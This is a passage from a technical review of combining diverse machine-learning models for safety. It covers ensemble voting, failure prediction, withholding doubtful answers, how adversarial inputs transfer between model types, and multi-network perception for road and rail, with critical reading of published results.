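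The researchers then built ensembles from one tree-based model, one network for tables and one for pictures. They tried 36 sets of members and several ways of combining them, including majority votes, averages and small models that learned to weigh the members' outputs, for a total of 324 ensembles. The best averaged 0.864. This is no real improvement on the forest alone, which the paper reports as 0.861 in one place and 0.865 in another. Majority voting did worse than the best learned combinations, which mostly followed the tree-based member.

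Greater disagreement among the members did not produce better ensembles. The most successful ones contained the random forest, the most accurate member. This result appears to contradict TabArena, probably because the networks in this study were much less accurate than the trees, whereas the best networks in TabArena were about as accurate as the trees. The two studies also used different data and different methods of combination, which could account for the difference instead. Machida found the same problem of unequal accuracy with images, but with the roles reversed.

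Zoppi and colleagues required their ensembles to give an answer every time. Their results therefore do not rule out using a network to check a forest and withholding the answer if the two differ. To judge that, a developer needs the number of joint errors, which is easy to calculate from the disagreement between two variants if their error rates are also known:

P(both wrong) = (error of A + error of B − disagreement) / 2

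Suppose a forest is wrong on 2% of inputs, a network is wrong on 5%, and exactly one of them is right on 4%. Both are then wrong on 1.5% of inputs, so the network misses three quarters of the forest's errors.

### Predicting software failures

In *Improving Failure Prediction by Ensembling the Decisions of Machine Learning Models*, Campos, Costa and Vieira (2019) tried to predict when an operating system would crash or hang, early enough to save data or restart parts of the system. Their data came from computers running Windows XP, into which other researchers had inserted software faults. The data contained 48,937 normal examples, 832 that preceded a hang and 145 that preceded a crash, each with 233 measurements.

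The study combined different learning algorithms, but all of them used decision trees, which had performed best in the group's earlier work. The candidates included random forests, gradient boosting and bagging, which trains each tree on a random sample of the data. Because the data contained few failures, the researchers trained some candidates on data with extra failure examples (oversampling) and others on data with most of the normal examples removed (undersampling). The rest learned from the original data.

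The researchers compared three ways of combining the models. A plurality vote picks the most common answer, averaging picks the class with the highest mean probability, and stacking trains another model to combine the outputs. They used neural networks only as the combining model in stacking.

| | Normal, right | Hangs, right | Crashes, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 99.8% | 92.2% | 96.2% |
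| Three best models, plurality vote | 99.8% | 91.4% | 96.0% |
| Three best models, averaged | 99.9% | 93.6% | 97.5% |
| Best ensemble, plurality vote | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| Best ensemble, averaged | 99.8% | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| Best ensemble, stacked with a network | 99.8% | 97.6% | 96.8% |

A vote among the three best models was slightly worse than the best of them alone, but the best averaged ensemble misclassified about 23 of the 977 failure examples, compared with about 70 for the best single model. Both raised false alarms on roughly 0.2% of normal examples, or about 100 in total.

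Whether a false-alarm rate of 0.2% is acceptable depends on how rare failures are. Failures made up 2% of this dataset, so correct warnings outnumbered false ones by more than nine to one. If only one reading in 10,000 preceded a failure, the same system would raise about 20 false alarms for each correct warning. Campos and colleagues chose a score that favours catching failures over avoiding false alarms, and they note that a bank and an ordinary company website might want to balance the two differently.

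Differences in technique contributed little to the success of the best averaged ensemble. Two of its three members used gradient boosting, one with oversampling and the other with undersampling. The third used bagging on the original data. The undersampled model caught the most failures but also raised more false alarms, which the other two helped to suppress. This agrees with Sharkey and Sharkey's view that differences in training data matter more than differences between algorithms.

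Combining the models also lost correct answers. There were 952 normal examples that only bagging classified correctly, and the ensemble got 19 of them right. The undersampled model recognised every crash that the other two did and some that they missed. If the system raised an alarm whenever any member predicted a crash, the other two would add false alarms without catching any more crashes.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers tried 4,029 combinations and reported the best one's results on the same data they had used to choose it, which probably makes it look better than it is. The failure examples came from only 89 failing runs of the computers, with about eleven examples per run. If examples from one run ended up in both the training and the test data, the models had an easier task than predicting a new failure.

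Diversity measures were of limited help in finding the best ensemble. Of the three ensembles that the researchers examined closely, the best was also the most diverse, but the least accurate was more diverse than the second most accurate by five of six measures. This is broadly consistent with Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A developer can use some models to decide whether to trust another, instead of having them all vote. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes SPROUT, a program that wraps around a classifier and blocks answers it rates as likely to be wrong. The rest of the system then receives no answer, which it can detect, instead of a silent error.

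SPROUT can never increase the number of right answers. It can only remove wrong ones, usually at the cost of some right ones:

errors that remain = original errors − errors withheld

right answers that remain = original right answers − right answers withheld

SPROUT judges an answer by calculating several measures of uncertainty. Some use the classifier's confidence, and others test whether the input resembles the training data. Several compare the classifier's answer with those of other models: XGBoost, a group of three tree-based models, a group of three simple statistical models, and four versions of naive Bayes, another statistical method. A random forest then uses all the measures to decide whether to withhold the answer.

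The researchers trained this forest on results from 29 datasets and tested it on four others: two of network intrusions, one of fingerprints and the MNIST digits. They wrapped eight kinds of classifier, including decision trees, random forests, logistic regression (a simple linear method) and two neural networks. SPROUT always left fewer errors than the unwrapped classifier made, but the price varied. The following figures are for 1,000 inputs from each of the two intrusion datasets:

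| | Logistic regression, SDN20 data | Decision tree, UNSW data |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without SPROUT | 226 | 148 |
| Errors withheld | 226 | 74 |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 74 |
| Right answers withheld | 0.1 | 50 |

The first result is almost perfect, but logistic regression was a weak classifier on this data, and the models checking it were much stronger. A developer who can run XGBoost as a checker should first test whether it would do better as the main classifier. The decision tree is a harder test. SPROUT caught half of the tree's errors and withheld two right answers for every three errors, far better than the nearly eight right answers per error in the digit experiment. The comparison is rough because the tree made many more errors.

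SPROUT also suggests that other models can provide useful information about a classifier's errors on tabular data. The forest that makes the final decision gives each measure an importance score, with the scores adding up to 1. The four comparisons with other models account for 0.58, and a measure of how much a set of bagged trees disagree among themselves accounts for another 0.29. The two measures of the classifier's own confidence account for only 0.06. However, importance scores can mislead when measures overlap, and they do not show how many errors a simple confidence threshold would have caught.

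SPROUT is one of several designs for withholding answers. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such designs, including voting, stacking and safety wrappers, on tables and images. It recommended screening the inputs if the system can tolerate more missing answers, and found that recovery blocks perform better if accuracy matters most. In a classical recovery block, a second program takes over when a check rejects the first one's answer. The designs mainly turned errors into missing answers and did not make the classifiers right more often.

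Khokhar and colleagues also extend the double-fault measure to any number of variants by counting the inputs that all of them misclassify. In Machida's terms, this is 1 − Cov. They recommend keeping this measure low and disagreement high, but high disagreement is useful only if it exposes errors.

TabArena, SPROUT, the intrusion study and the failure-prediction study all leave out support vector machines, so none of them shows how often the three techniques fail together on tabular data. For TabArena, Erickson and colleagues saved each model's predictions on the test data as well as its scores, so a researcher could train a support vector machine on the same splits and count the rows where it, a forest and a network all fail.

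## Adversarial inputs that mislead several techniques at once

The experiments so far measured how often variants fail together on unaltered inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. It transfers if it also misleads another model. Attackers can use transfer to fool a model they have no access to, by preparing inputs on a model of their own.

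An adversarial input that transfers from one variant to another causes a joint failure, which ordinary testing is bad at finding. If two variants fail together on one input in a million, a test with 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of finding no joint failure. An attacker can keep searching until one turns up. Littlewood and Miller's formula for joint failures, E[θA θB], is an average over the inputs expected in normal use. An attacker chooses the inputs, so even a negative covariance between θA and θB in normal use does not limit how often an attack succeeds.

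### Five techniques on the same digits

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained five models on the same 50,000 MNIST digits: a deep neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the most common class among the most similar training images. They altered test digits to mislead one model, then counted how many of the altered digits each model misclassified. They also tested a vote that returned the most common of the five predictions.

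| Model tested | Digits altered to mislead | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Logistic regression | 91.4% |
| Decision tree | Logistic regression | 87.4% |
| Vote among all five | Logistic regression | 44.1% |
| Decision tree | Range across sources | 47.2% to 89.3% |
| Deep network | Range across sources | 0.8% to 38.3% |

The decision tree was the most vulnerable and the network the least. The nearest-neighbour classifier was also fairly robust, while logistic regression and the support vector machine were not. On the digits altered to mislead logistic regression, the vote did much better than the tree or the support vector machine, but worse than the network alone, which never misread more than 38.3%. On at least 5.8% of those digits, the network was right and the vote was wrong. Weaker variants had caused the same kind of error in Machida's tests, without any attacker.

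Adversarial inputs can transfer much better from one technique to another than in the opposite direction, partly because of how the experiment was done. Digits altered to mislead the network, logistic regression or the support vector machine had changed by 11.5% on average. The method for decision trees could not be adjusted to match, and changed the digits by only 1.05%. This smaller change may explain the low transfer from the tree.

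However, unequal alterations are only part of the explanation. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) describes a test that used the same method to attack 50 small networks and 50 linear support vector machines.

In that 2018 study, digits altered to mislead the networks fooled the support vector machines much more often than random noise did, but digits altered to mislead the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did. A developer therefore has to test transfer in both directions.

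Training models on different data did not prevent transfer either. Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each technique on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of the adversarial examples transferred between the logistic regression models, and at least 49% between the neural networks. The attacker also did not need to know which technique a classifier used. After 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, Papernot and colleagues could make Amazon's misclassify 96.2% of altered digits and Google's 88.9%, although Google had not disclosed how its classifier worked.

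### Why examples transfer

A common explanation for why adversarial inputs transfer between models is that models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries, so a change that pushes an input across one boundary often pushes it across the others. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites experimental evidence for this and argues that transfer would be impossible if models relied on distinct, robust features. Models trained on the same examples are unlikely to do so, since the same features are useful to all of them.

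Some recent evidence fits this explanation. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports attacks on language models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. The researchers prepared their examples on XGBoost, a neural network or logistic regression, none of which resembles a language model. Averaged over eight combinations of model and dataset, examples from logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time and those from XGBoost 50.1%, so the technique used to prepare the attack evidently made little difference. The researchers note that this does not prove a mechanism.

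Many attacks on neural networks depend on the gradient, which shows how a model's output responds to small changes in each input value. Decision trees might seem protected because their output changes only in jumps, which leaves an attacker no useful gradient. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) therefore proposed replacing the last layers of a network with a random forest.

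But an attacker doesn't need the tree's gradient. They can search by trial and error, or prepare examples on a neural network and rely on them transferring to the tree. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a random search that used only the model's output scores was very effective against XGBoost on phishing data. Transfer worked even against a tree that was hard to imitate. Of the models Papernot and colleagues tested, the decision tree was the hardest to copy, since networks trained to do so agreed with it on at most 63% of test digits, but transferred examples misled it more than any of the others.

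### Networks and tree ensembles on tables

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how well adversarial inputs made against neural networks transfer to a random forest and XGBoost, and vice versa. They used data on credit applications, phishing and legitimate web addresses, and patients in intensive care. The altered rows had to remain plausible, so a salary, for example, could not become negative. The table gives the percentage of rows from the class of interest that each model still classified correctly. VIME is one of the five specialised neural networks they tested.

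| Data and model tested | Unaltered | Altered to mislead VIME | Altered to mislead the forest | Altered to mislead XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: VIME | 67.1 | 2.8 | 53.4 | 50.7 |
| Credit: random forest | 64.6 | 6.5 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| Credit: XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.2 | 42.1 | 10.3 |
| Web addresses: VIME | 92.5 | 47.1 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Web addresses: random forest | 95.9 | 80.5 | 48.3 | 78.8 |
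| Web addresses: XGBoost | 97.4 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 16.3 |
| Intensive care: VIME | 72.3 | 50.3 | 71.7 | 70.1 |
| Intensive care: random forest | 49.3 | 42.6 | 11.0 | 33.6 |
| Intensive care: XGBoost | 80.4 | 66.5 | 72.3 | 35.7 |

On the credit data, adversarial examples made for VIME, a neural network, misled the forest more often than examples made for the forest itself. The direct attack was weaker because the researchers could use gradients against VIME but only search against the forest.

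These figures also imply limits on a vote among the three models. A majority vote can be right on at most 9.3% of the credit rows altered to mislead VIME, because it needs VIME or the forest to be right. All three models are wrong on at least 80.5% of these rows. Since there are only two classes, they then give the same wrong answer, which a unanimity rule would accept without warning. On unaltered rows, all three are wrong on at most 32.1%.

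On the intensive-care data, by contrast, examples made to fool the forest cut its score from 49.3% to 11.0% but hardly affected VIME. The forest and XGBoost would disagree on at least 61% of these rows, which would expose many of the attacks. But they would also disagree on at least 31% of the unaltered rows, because the forest was much weaker to begin with.

Two neural networks could also differ more from each other than a network differed from a forest. On the credit data, a network called STG scored 66.0% on unaltered rows and at least 59.8% on examples made for any other model. Another network, RLN, fell from 68.1% to 7.6% on the examples made for VIME. Whether a variant is a network or a tree is therefore a poor guide to whether it will withstand an attack.

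An experiment with real ensembles supports this. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) combined intrusion detectors by majority vote, by averaging and by a learned rule. On the test set for transferred attacks, the ensembles had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) of 0.87, which was lower than either LightGBM or a neural network scored alone.

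### Hand-made image features

Another possible defence is to give the variants different descriptions of the input. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, altered small photographs to mislead a deep network, then tested them on classifiers that received only a summary of the edge directions in each part of the image. They report that accuracy still fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value at the smaller of two alteration sizes, and conclude that such summaries offer no inherent protection.

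The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest, because the altered photographs came from the same images the classifiers had learned from. Their accuracy on unaltered images was partly memory. Cross-validation, which tests a model on images held back from training, gives a better starting point:

| Classifier, with the basic edge features | Held-back images | Training images | Altered training images |
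|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, radial kernel | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |

Most of the radial-kernel SVM's apparent loss of accuracy disappears when held-out images are the baseline, and the nearest-neighbour classifier did better on altered images than on new ones. Only the linear SVM, which had memorised little, shows a large loss that memorisation can't explain. A test with random noise of the same size would help separate the effect of memorisation from that of the adversarial changes. The study also used only one dataset and one source network, without repeated runs.

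Hsain and colleagues also compared two attack methods. The one that was more effective against the source network was less effective against the other classifiers in all 40 combinations of classifier and settings. They suggest that the method that worked better on the source network exploited peculiarities of that network that the edge features did not preserve. An attack tuned closely to one variant may therefore transfer less well to the others.

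### Attackers who know about the ensemble

The usual argument for an ensemble is that an attacker has to fool a majority of its members, which is harder than fooling one. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) repeats this argument but notes that advanced transferable attacks can deceive several members at once. An attack's success also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) distinguishes a static adversary, who is unaware of the defence, from an adaptive one, who knows it and adjusts the attack. The paper tested three combinations of defences against adaptive attacks and concluded that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one.

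An adaptive attacker can target the whole ensemble. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) favours diverse ensembles but acknowledges that a model protected by a fixed committee is "just another target model". In its experiments, diverse networks resisted both attacks prepared in advance and attacks by an adversary who could query the protected system but not see inside it. But existing attacks still work if the adversary can prepare examples against the model and its committee together.

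In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) extended such tests to ensembles that mix deep networks with tree models, using 15 attack methods and five security datasets covering network intrusions, malware and spam. Combining models did not guarantee more robustness than a single model, and adaptive attacks easily defeated simple ensemble defences. The researchers report better results from retraining the models on examples from several attacks at once, with weights chosen to cover the most damaging combination.

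Keeping some variants secret can help. *What's in the box?!* (2021) tested four networks trained to have different weaknesses. Any network the attacker had used to prepare the adversarial examples dropped to almost zero accuracy on them, while the others remained quite accurate. The experiment covered only neural networks, which were meant to be deployed one at a time. In a voting system, a secret third variant could not save the majority if the attacker had fooled the other two, but it could still break unanimity if the system required it. The protection would last only until the attacker obtained the variant or learned to imitate it.

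### When disagreement exposes an attack

Transfer between particular models can be very low. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested models that read marks on ballots and found some transfer in every case, but only 0.6% between one pair of networks. For that pair, nearly every example that fooled the first network would have made the two disagree. This result covers one pair under particular attacks, and an attacker with both networks could look for examples that fool both.

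When a task has many classes, a unanimity rule may also catch an attack that fools every variant, because the variants may give different wrong answers. The 2020 survey reports that attacks designed to produce one particular wrong answer generally do not produce that same answer in other models. A detector that only distinguishes harmless from malicious inputs lacks this protection, because each input has only one possible wrong answer.

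Making the individual variants harder to mislead also helps. In the phishing experiment, retraining XGBoost with altered examples raised its robustness index against the random search from 0.372 to 0.755, close to the random forest's 0.769, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary inputs by only 0.1 percentage points. The same retraining was too aggressive for the forest and made it less robust to moderate alterations, so *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* does not support retraining every variant in the same way.

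An ensemble can also resist attacks but raise too many false alarms. *NatGVD* (2025) tested ensembles of detectors that look for security flaws in program code, using 13,870 altered programs that had fooled at least one of three detectors. The ensembles offered some defence but flagged many sound programs as vulnerable, possibly too many for practical use. Retraining one detector on altered programs instead cut the share of such programs that escaped detection to 7.5% in the best case.

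## Road and rail perception: combining different neural networks

Recent safety work on cameras for cars and trains still combines several variants, but now uses only neural networks of different designs. Shunsuke Nagao and Fumio Machida compare seven object detectors in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. Studies from 2025 each combine three networks to read traffic signs, find the track ahead of a train or detect other vehicles.

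Lower accuracy on images is probably much of the reason the newer studies leave out the older techniques. In Machida's 2019 experiment, the two older techniques each made more than twice as many errors on traffic signs as the network did, which made the combined vote less accurate. But the newer studies do not give this reason, and none tested the older techniques on its own task.

The tasks have also changed from giving each image one label to labelling about two million pixels, as a system must do to mark the track ahead of a train. A support vector machine or a forest could do this only as part of a larger program that first prepares the image. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) mentions older methods that look for lines and corners. They work well on individual scenes and are easier to get approved for safety use, but they cope poorly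 when the scene changes as the train moves. Easier approval is a reason to keep a simple variant even if it is less accurate, but none of these studies tested this option.

Variants can differ in accuracy even when all of them are neural networks. In the traffic-sign study, the weakest network makes three times as many errors as the best one, so the weaker networks can still outvote the best one when it is right.

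### Counting errors object by object

A detector has to find every object in a picture, draw a box around each and label it. It can miss an object, label it wrongly or report one that isn't there. Nagao and Machida count a box as correct if it has the right label and its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least half. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

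Machida's original Cov and Cer count whole images, so a single missed object makes the entire image an error. Nagao and Machida redefine both measures for individual objects. For each image, let O be the set of all real objects plus all false detections by any of the detectors. Then

Cov = 1 − average over images of (errors that every detector makes) / |O|

Cer = 1 − average over images of (errors that at least one detector makes) / |O|

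Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Under the old definitions, Cov and Cer are both 0 for this image, because neither detector found all three objects. Under the new definitions, Cov is 2/3 and Cer is 1/3.

A false detection counts as covered if at least one other detector did not make it, so adding a broken detector can raise Cov. For example, a detector that finds two of three objects and reports a fourth that isn't there makes 2 errors among 4 items, so its Cov is 0.5. If a second detector that never reports anything is added, both miss the third object but only the first makes the false detection, so Cov rises to 0.75 while Cer falls to 0. A high Cov with a low Cer can therefore mean either that the detectors complement each other or that one of them is poor.

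### Which detectors share fewer errors

Nagao and Machida's main experiment used 2,000 images from a camera at the front of a car in CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies the correct boxes automatically. Three of the seven detectors, YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, are small models from one family. RT-DETR is a transformer. RetinaNet and FCOS are convolutional networks that use the same type of feature extractor, and SSD is an older convolutional design. The researchers tested all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three.

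RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD had the highest Cov of any group, 0.9465, compared with 0.8690 for the three YOLO models. More accurate detectors also raise Cov, however, so a fair comparison has to take error rates into account. For two detectors, the average error rate is 1 − (Cov + Cer)/2, and the rate at which both are wrong is 1 − Cov:

| Pair | Average error rate | Both wrong | Share of errors in common |
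|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.188 | 0.145 | 77% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 0.228 | 0.158 | 69% |
| RT-DETR and FCOS | 0.185 | 0.083 | 45% |
| FCOS and SSD | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |

YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n are about as accurate as RT-DETR and FCOS but have far more errors in common. This is good evidence that different designs can reduce the overlap in errors even when accuracy stays the same. They do not always do so, since SSD and YOLOv5n come from different families but have the lowest Cov of all 21 pairs, 0.8417. Even FCOS and SSD share nearly twice as many errors as independent detectors would, though this figure is rough because false detections do not have a fixed number of chances to occur.

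To extend a pair, Nagao and Machida recommend adding a detector that has a low Cer with both existing ones. For FCOS and SSD, this rule selects RT-DETR, which does give the highest Cov. It ranks the other candidates less well. YOLOv5n has the second-lowest average Cer with the pair, but adding it gives the second-lowest Cov of the five possible groups. The rule would also favour the broken detector that never reports anything. With only seven candidates, a developer can test every group instead, as the researchers did.

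### Why the voting rule matters

Cov is only an upper limit, and a real voter needs a fixed rule. Nagao and Machida group the boxes that overlap and have the same name, then apply one of three rules:

- The affirmative rule keeps every group, even if only one detector reported the object.
- The consensus rule keeps a group if at least half of the detectors reported the object.
- The unanimous rule keeps a group only if all of them did.

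If only one of three detectors reports a pedestrian, the affirmative rule keeps the report and the other two rules drop it. Cov counts this disagreement as covered whether or not the pedestrian is real, but none of the three rules is right in both cases.

The researchers scored the combined output by mean average precision (mAP). A detector gives each box a confidence score. Accepting only the most confident boxes avoids false detections but misses objects, while accepting more boxes finds more objects but also lets in more false detections. Precision is the share of accepted boxes that are correct. Average precision is the average of this share over the range from finding few of the objects to finding all of them, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the types of object. A perfect detector scores 1.

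The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. The table shows what happened when the researchers started with YOLOv8n and added RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD in that order:

| Detectors | Cov | Cer | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | Votes needed for consensus | mAP, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 1 of 1 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 1 of 2 | 0.521 |
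| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 2 of 3 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 2 of 4 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 3 of 5 | 0.410 |

Cov rises with each added detector, but the only combination that beats RetinaNet is four detectors under the consensus rule, which scores 0.609. Adding a fifth lowers the score to 0.559.

The fifth detector, SSD, is the weakest of the five, with an mAP of 0.427 by itself. Adding it also makes the consensus rule stricter, because "at least half" means two out of four detectors but three out of five. Each detector added after the second changes the required share of votes, and the consensus score moves in the opposite direction each time. Part of the apparent effect of adding detectors may therefore come from rounding the number of votes. SSD itself probably did some harm too, since the affirmative score, which does not depend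 on a required share, also fell when it was added.

No group of three beat RetinaNet under the consensus rule, where the best group scored 0.571. The highest score for any group of three was 0.593, under the affirmative rule. The group with the highest Cov scored 0.556 under the affirmative rule, 0.557 under consensus and 0.412 under unanimity, so despite its diversity, it did not outperform RetinaNet under any of the rules.

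Nagao and Machida suggest using the affirmative or consensus voting rule when Cov is high and the unanimous rule when Cer is high. They base this on correlations with mAP across the 35 groups. For Cov, the correlation was 0.72 under the affirmative rule, 0.61 under consensus and 0.41 under unanimity. Cer correlated noticeably only with the unanimous score, at 0.47. These figures come from only seven detectors, each of which appears in 15 of the groups, so other detectors might give different values. For safety, the choice of rule should also depend on which error is worse. mAP gives no more weight to a missed pedestrian than to a missed parked car, and a cautious designer might accept the affirmative rule's false alarms to avoid missing pedestrians.

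The researchers also gave one detector, YOLOv8n, pictures from up to five cameras mounted side by side. Cov rose from 0.806 to 0.903, but every combination scored worse than the central camera alone under every rule. Much of this loss occurs because a camera 60 centimetres to the side shows the same car in a different part of the picture, so its box may no longer match the one from the central camera. Different viewpoints might help more if the system first converted all boxes to a common position.

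### Votes that use confidence

A vote can also take into account each variant's confidence. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* tests this with the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on photographs of German traffic signs.

Linyun Gao, Qiang Wen and Fumio Machida rated the danger of mistaking each sign for every other sign. A harmless confusion scores 0, a minor one 1, and a serious one, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, 10. A network's risk is its average score per image, and its weight in the vote is inversely proportional to that risk. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126.

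With a single vote per network, EfficientNetB0 would always win, because it has more than half of the total weight. The researchers therefore favour weighted soft voting, which multiplies each network's probability for each sign by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose that EfficientNetB0 gives a probability of 0.50 to a limit of 60 and 0.45 to a limit of 80, while the other two both give 0.90 to 80. The total for 80 is

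0.573 × 0.45 + 0.301 × 0.90 + 0.126 × 0.90 = 0.64

The total for 60 can't exceed 0.33, so the two weaker networks prevail. They could not do so if EfficientNetB0 were nearly certain.

The researchers used half of the 12,630 test images to set the weights and the other half to compare the voting methods:

| | Accuracy | Serious errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
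| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote was again worse than the best network. When all three networks disagreed, the system used the answer from AlexNet, the least reliable of them, so a different fallback might have improved the result. A safety system could have withheld its answer in those cases.

Weighted soft voting prevented 6 of the 17 serious errors, but when the researchers divided the test images differently, it reduced serious errors only from 16 to 14, and minor ones rose from 25 to 28. These counts also depend on the researchers' danger ratings. For example, they rated mistaking a stop sign for "go right" as harmless, which many safety engineers would dispute.

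In the rail study by researchers at HTW Berlin, confidence was more useful for detecting errors than for choosing the best answer. The study combined three networks that mark the pixels belonging to the track ahead. Two, VGG16-UNet and MobileNet–SegNet, reached an average IoU of about 0.95 with the correct track. The third, a much smaller network called WCID, did slightly worse. The researchers tested the combinations on 2,328 images from the Nordland line in Norway.

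One method used the output of whichever network was most confident. It picked the most accurate of the three outputs on 56.9% of the images and the least accurate on just over 10%. The other method took a majority vote for each pixel. If the networks wrongly mark different parts of the image, the vote can remove all these mistakes and produce a better result than any single network.

The pixel vote was more accurate than the best of the three outputs on 32% of the images and more accurate than the middle one on almost 85%. It was worse than all three on only 13 images, by at most 0.01. The best output is a demanding baseline because it can come from a different network on each image and can only be identified using the correct answer. Comparing the vote with the best network over the whole test set would better measure the gain from running three. The distributions of scores suggest that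 this gain was small, since the vote performed about as well as the two stronger networks.

To detect errors, the researchers adjusted the combined output's confidence for disagreement:

final confidence = confidence of the combined output × average IoU between the networks' outputs

Suppose two networks mark nearly the same track, with an IoU of 0.9, and the third finds no track. The average IoU of the three pairs is (0.9 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.3, so the final confidence cannot exceed 0.3. The train would slow down or stop, because this is below the researchers' limit of 0.56. If all three networks mark the same wrong track, their agreement remains high and the adjustment does not help.

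The adjusted confidence matched the quality of the outputs better than the individual networks' scores did. But the researchers chose the limit of 0.56 using the same images they used for the evaluation, and they did not publish how many dangerous errors it caught or how many good outputs it rejected. They note that most of the test images were simple and that IoU is a poor measure of danger, since it does not show how far the predicted centre of the track is from the true one. They also did not test for statistical significance.

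### Altered images, poor light and damaged models

Different designs could help more when conditions change, because the networks may react differently to a degraded image. An example from *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* only partly supports this. In a dark tunnel, MobileNet–SegNet found no track but reported a confidence of 1.0, while the other two networks found parts of the track. Their disagreement revealed the problem, but the darkness had affected all three networks, and the method that used the most confident network's output selected the empty one.

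Gao, Wen and Machida tested their traffic-sign networks on images that an attacker had altered. A simple attack that changes the image in one step had little effect on any of the networks. A stronger attack, which improves the alteration in ten small steps, caused many more errors. The figures are for the weaker of its two settings:

| | Accuracy | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 46.9% | 539 |
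| VGG16 alone | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted vote without confidence | 60.7% | 62 |
| Weighted soft vote | 62.2% | 48 |

The researchers use AlexNet as their baseline, which makes the improvement look very large. Compared with EfficientNetB0, weighted soft voting reduced serious errors from 118 to 48. The majority vote was more accurate than EfficientNetB0 but made nearly three times as many serious errors, so accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of safety.

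Even the comparison with EfficientNetB0 may be unfair. The weighted vote without confidence should always match EfficientNetB0's answer, and the two had identical results on unaltered images. Under attack, however, the weighted vote made 62 serious errors and EfficientNetB0 made 118, most likely because the researchers tested them on different altered images. In that case, EfficientNetB0 would have made about 62 serious errors on the combined system's images, and soft voting would have prevented only 14 of them. The study also does not specify which network the attacker targeted, which can strongly affect how well an attack transfers. With any voting method, the system still misread more than a third of the signs.

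On ArTS, a second collection of signs, the same attack caused 15 serious errors with weighted soft voting, 26 with VGG16 alone and 43 with a majority vote. Again, the voting method determined whether the combined networks did better or worse than the best single network.

Attacks and hardware faults can also damage the models. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, a 2025 conference paper by Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, proposes that, at fixed intervals, the system restart one model and reload it from a safe copy, even if that model shows no sign of damage. This limits how long an undetected fault can last and makes it less likely that two models are damaged at once.

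The researchers first calculated the effect for three networks that read traffic signs, with a renewal every 300 seconds. They estimated the networks' error rates with and without damage by testing each network before and after inserting random faults. On average, about 44% of the errors of the less accurate network in a pair were also errors of the other. The calculated reliability was:

| | Without periodic renewal | With periodic renewal |
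|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two networks | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three networks | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Two networks did better than three because the two-network system gives no answer when its networks disagree, and the calculation does not count this as an error. Overlapping errors reduced the benefit of the extra networks. Without periodic renewal, increasing the overlap from 0.1 to 1 lowered the reliability of two networks by about 13% and that of three by about 26%.

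These figures are rough estimates. The calculation implausibly gives a higher reliability when all three networks are damaged (0.927) than when only one is (0.882).

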